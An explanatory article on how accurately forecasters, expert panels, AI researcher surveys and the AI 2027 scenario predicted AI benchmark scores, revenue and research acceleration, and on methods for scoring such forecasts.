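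Early results are available for the 2026 predictions of Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the first survey, in 2025. She published them on January 14 and wrote a month later that those on software engineering already felt "much too conservative". *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her August check of ten predictions, includes one that AI would probably not match a typical ten-year-old at Pokémon or a similarly difficult video game. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after several months of play, and a month later Claude Fable finished a related game in about 50 hours.

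Results from the middle of a year, however, make forecasters look too cautious more often than too bold. One success in May disproves a prediction that AI will not do something by December, but nothing can disprove a prediction that it will until December.

### How did earlier forecasters do?

From December 2018 to December 2019, the AI Index ran a forecasting tournament with Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from the public. The organisers interviewed people to find out what policymakers would want to know and wrote 100 questions, which drew about 2,700 predictions. Mishra and colleagues report an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions resolved by then, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50% every time.

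That comparison is too easy. If 18% of the resolved questions had ended in "yes", a forecaster who said 18% every time would have scored about 0.148 (0.18 × 0.82), almost the same as the crowd's 0.146. If the share was smaller, a forecaster who always gave that share would have beaten the crowd. The published figures don't include the share, so the crowd's score could reflect skill or a set of questions on which "no" was usually right. The score also doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, and many questions were still open.

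In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters on Hypermind, a platform with cash prizes, to predict AI scores on four benchmarks. They expected AI to pass 50% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, by 2025. Steinhardt thought this was bold, because the best score at the time was 6.9%. AI passed 50% in June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
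|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The forecasters were too cautious about both outcomes, which fell outside the ranges they had considered 90% likely, but they expected faster progress than occurred on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images. Steinhardt later published his own forecasts for 2023. He and the Metaculus crowd predicted that year's MATH and MMLU results well, which suggests that forecasters can learn from a large error.

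The lesson did not reach everyone. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the 38 of 172 questions that have been resolved, and gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened in AI:

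| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Language models improved faster than expected, which affected all four rows, so the rows are not independent failures. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain these underestimates, because the same people expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster thought machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed 0.01 million.

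Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the extended trend either. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which simple rules work well. The extended trend is still a demanding standard for an annual report, since extending a trend takes almost no effort.

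### What did AI researchers expect?

The longest series of forecasts comes from surveys that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would be able to do particular tasks. It also asked when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

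In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving trucks by 2027. The translation forecast was roughly right. Chatbots could write a passable school essay by the end of 2022, so the essay forecast was probably a few years too late. Driverless trucks began carrying paid loads in Texas in 2025, but only on a few routes, so the truck forecast may turn out to be too early.

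The forecasts for mathematics were much further off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, about 28 years before the median date. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and took part in other forecasting surveys, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

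Researchers' answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When the organisers asked about every occupation, the median was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions more than views about technology. A report that quotes a single date from such a survey makes the forecast look more precise than it is.

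### Has the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel done better?

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, and it also surveys superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. So far, the panel has mostly underestimated AI progress on the questions where its forecasts can be compared with events.

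One example is LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, which was five years earlier than predicted. However, a reader's comment under the post says the set had only 15 problems. The 2026 forecast would then be about two problems solved, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight.

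The panel made a similar error on METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest in spring 2026 was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

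Extending the trend would have been more accurate here too. Doubling every four months, the rate METR had reported in January, would have taken the time horizon from 1.5 hours to more than 6 by the end of December. The forecasters expected it to double only a little more than once. Todd, a panel member, predicted 6 hours.

Todd also compares the panel's forecasts with later results for other questions:

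| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had himself argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Some forecasts of slow change have held up. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

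Two of Todd's explanations for forecasting too low also apply to other forecasters. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated the importance of small gains at low scores. On a curve of steady improvement, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Item response theory gives nearly the same result, with the two rises corresponding to 0.71 and 0.81 units of ability. Forecasters who see a test rise from 2% to 4% in a year and expect it to keep gaining two points a year will therefore guess much too low.

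### What does scoring by pace measure?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story of how AI might develop, with dates and numbers. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research, and superintelligent AI follows before the end of 2027. Nearly every date in a story like this will be wrong, so readers would learn little from a list of its hits and misses.

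The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, grades it by pace. The question is how fast events have moved compared with the timetable:

Pace = time the scenario takes to reach a given point ÷ time the world takes to reach it

A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long as predicted. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario has a leading company reach $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took six months, reaching it in October. The pace on this measure was therefore about 0.33.

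With a June deadline, the same prediction would have been a miss, like Benaich and Hogarth's prediction that ASML would be worth $500 billion. A list of misses doesn't show that one company was four months late and the other took years longer. The State of AI Report's 2018 prediction about chips and the trade war came true about two years after publication instead of one, so the method would give it a pace of 0.5.

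Readers can also use pace to adjust a forecaster's later predictions. If events have run at two thirds of the predicted speed, readers can push the remaining dates back to match. Todd's similar rule for the heads of AI companies is that what they say will happen in six months tends to take six to eighteen months, a pace of 0.33 to 1.

The method has weaknesses that checking predictions against a deadline does not. It works only if the world follows roughly the same path as the scenario. An event that never happens has no pace, and leaving it out of the average makes the forecaster look more accurate. Unless someone sets a minimum pace in advance, the method can show that events are running behind the forecast, but not that the forecast was wrong.

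### How fast did events move compared with AI 2027?

| Grading | Overall pace |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% |
| August 2026 | 70–90% |

The first grading, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), covers 15 numerical predictions. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

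The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Counting each prediction equally gives a higher result because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figures because it considers computing power less central than what AI can do.

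The result also depends on whether one grades the published forecast or the intended one, because the AI Futures Project originally published a graph of time horizons that contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the model behind the scenario.

The estimate for uplift was low partly because the scenario's starting point was too high. The scenario came out before METR published its experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. The AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of how much AI had helped researchers at the start. By late 2025, AI gave about as much help as the scenario had assumed for early 2025, so little of the real progress during the year counted. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

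The AI Futures Project judged most of the descriptions in the scenario to be on schedule. The scenario correctly predicted that companies would advertise AI assistants for jobs such as ordering food or adding up a month's expenses, and that the assistants would struggle to win many users. Other descriptions were easy to get right, such as the account of how companies train a model to follow written rules, which was already true when the scenario came out. One description was wrong about competition rather than pace. The scenario gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months over rivals, but the AI Futures Project put the real gap between the top American companies at no more than two months.

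The August figure comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It is higher than February's, but the two gradings did not cover the same predictions. Lifland and his co-authors dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one on SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been much slower than predicted. They also dropped the late-2025 predictions on computing power and split uplift into two measures, one for public models and one for models inside the companies. Some of the apparent speed-up from 65% to as much as 90% must therefore come from the choice of predictions, and measuring how much would require grading the same set both times.

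Revenue had clearly sped up, though. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026 and $55 billion at the end of the year. Todd reports that Anthropic's was about $65 billion in September. Revenue had therefore reached a level in 17 months that the scenario did not reach in 21, which is more than 1.2 times the scenario's pace.

The scenario did worse on politics. In its section for mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this, although the scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind still looked roughly right. They also found that the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario had assumed.

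### Was the scenario its authors' real forecast?

AI 2027 treated 2027 as the most likely year, not the median. The most likely year can come well before the median if a forecaster thinks AI could also take much longer. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best human programmers was 2030, while the scenario has it in March 2027.

The scenario takes 23 months to reach that point, while Lifland's median implies about five years. Stretching the scenario's timetable evenly to match the median would slow it to roughly 40% of its original pace. Events graded at 75% of the scenario's pace therefore moved almost twice as fast as Lifland's median implied. This comparison is crude, because progress may not be even, but it explains how the same record can make the scenario look too fast and Lifland's forecast too slow.

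As evidence came in during 2025, the team moved its dates later. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that makes human programmers dispensable, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). AI programming had progressed faster over the previous three to five months than the team had expected.

The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4%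 chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Although one measure is five months ahead of the scenario, overall progress is still at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. METR would not have been surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the low end of that range would mean that AI had contributed little. But the scenario's most important claim is that AI will speed up its own development. If METR's central estimate is right, it is wrong to assume a constant pace for the rest of the timetable, and the dates of readers who stretched the remaining timetable by a third in August would now be too late.

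### Were the people surveyed representative?

None of these groups represents experts in general, and the least representative group made the most accurate benchmark forecasts. The AI Digest respondents were mostly early in their careers. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years of experience or less. Nine in ten expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. LEAP's members are more senior. At its launch, 41 of its 76 computer scientists were professors.

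FrontierMath allows a rough comparison of the AI Digest and LEAP forecasts. In the winter of 2024–25, the median AI Digest respondent expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, which was nearly exact. The respondents were mostly junior people who followed AI closely. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026, and most LEAP forecasts were lower still.

Nearly all the evidence comes from years of fast progress, when people who expect fast progress do well, so it doesn't show that believing in rapid progress makes people good forecasters. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. Three AI Futures Project staff members who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413, but each did worst on a benchmark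 where they had predicted too much progress.

### Does success on benchmarks carry over to larger questions?

Accurately forecasting a test score is weak evidence that someone is right about AI's effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate, so their short-term accuracy can't settle the dispute over extinction risk.

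A correct forecast about a benchmark may also be weak evidence of whether AI can do the work that the benchmark is supposed to represent. RE-Bench measures research engineering, and the median respondent was almost exactly right that AI would beat its human baseline in 2025. That did not mean that AI could do the job of an AI researcher, because RE-Bench tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once.

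METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. Both groups agreed that they would learn little from a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, since many expected models to saturate the test by 2027. They would have given more weight to AI that outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects. If AI could do that, the median expert put the chance of a threefold acceleration at 20.5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 18%.
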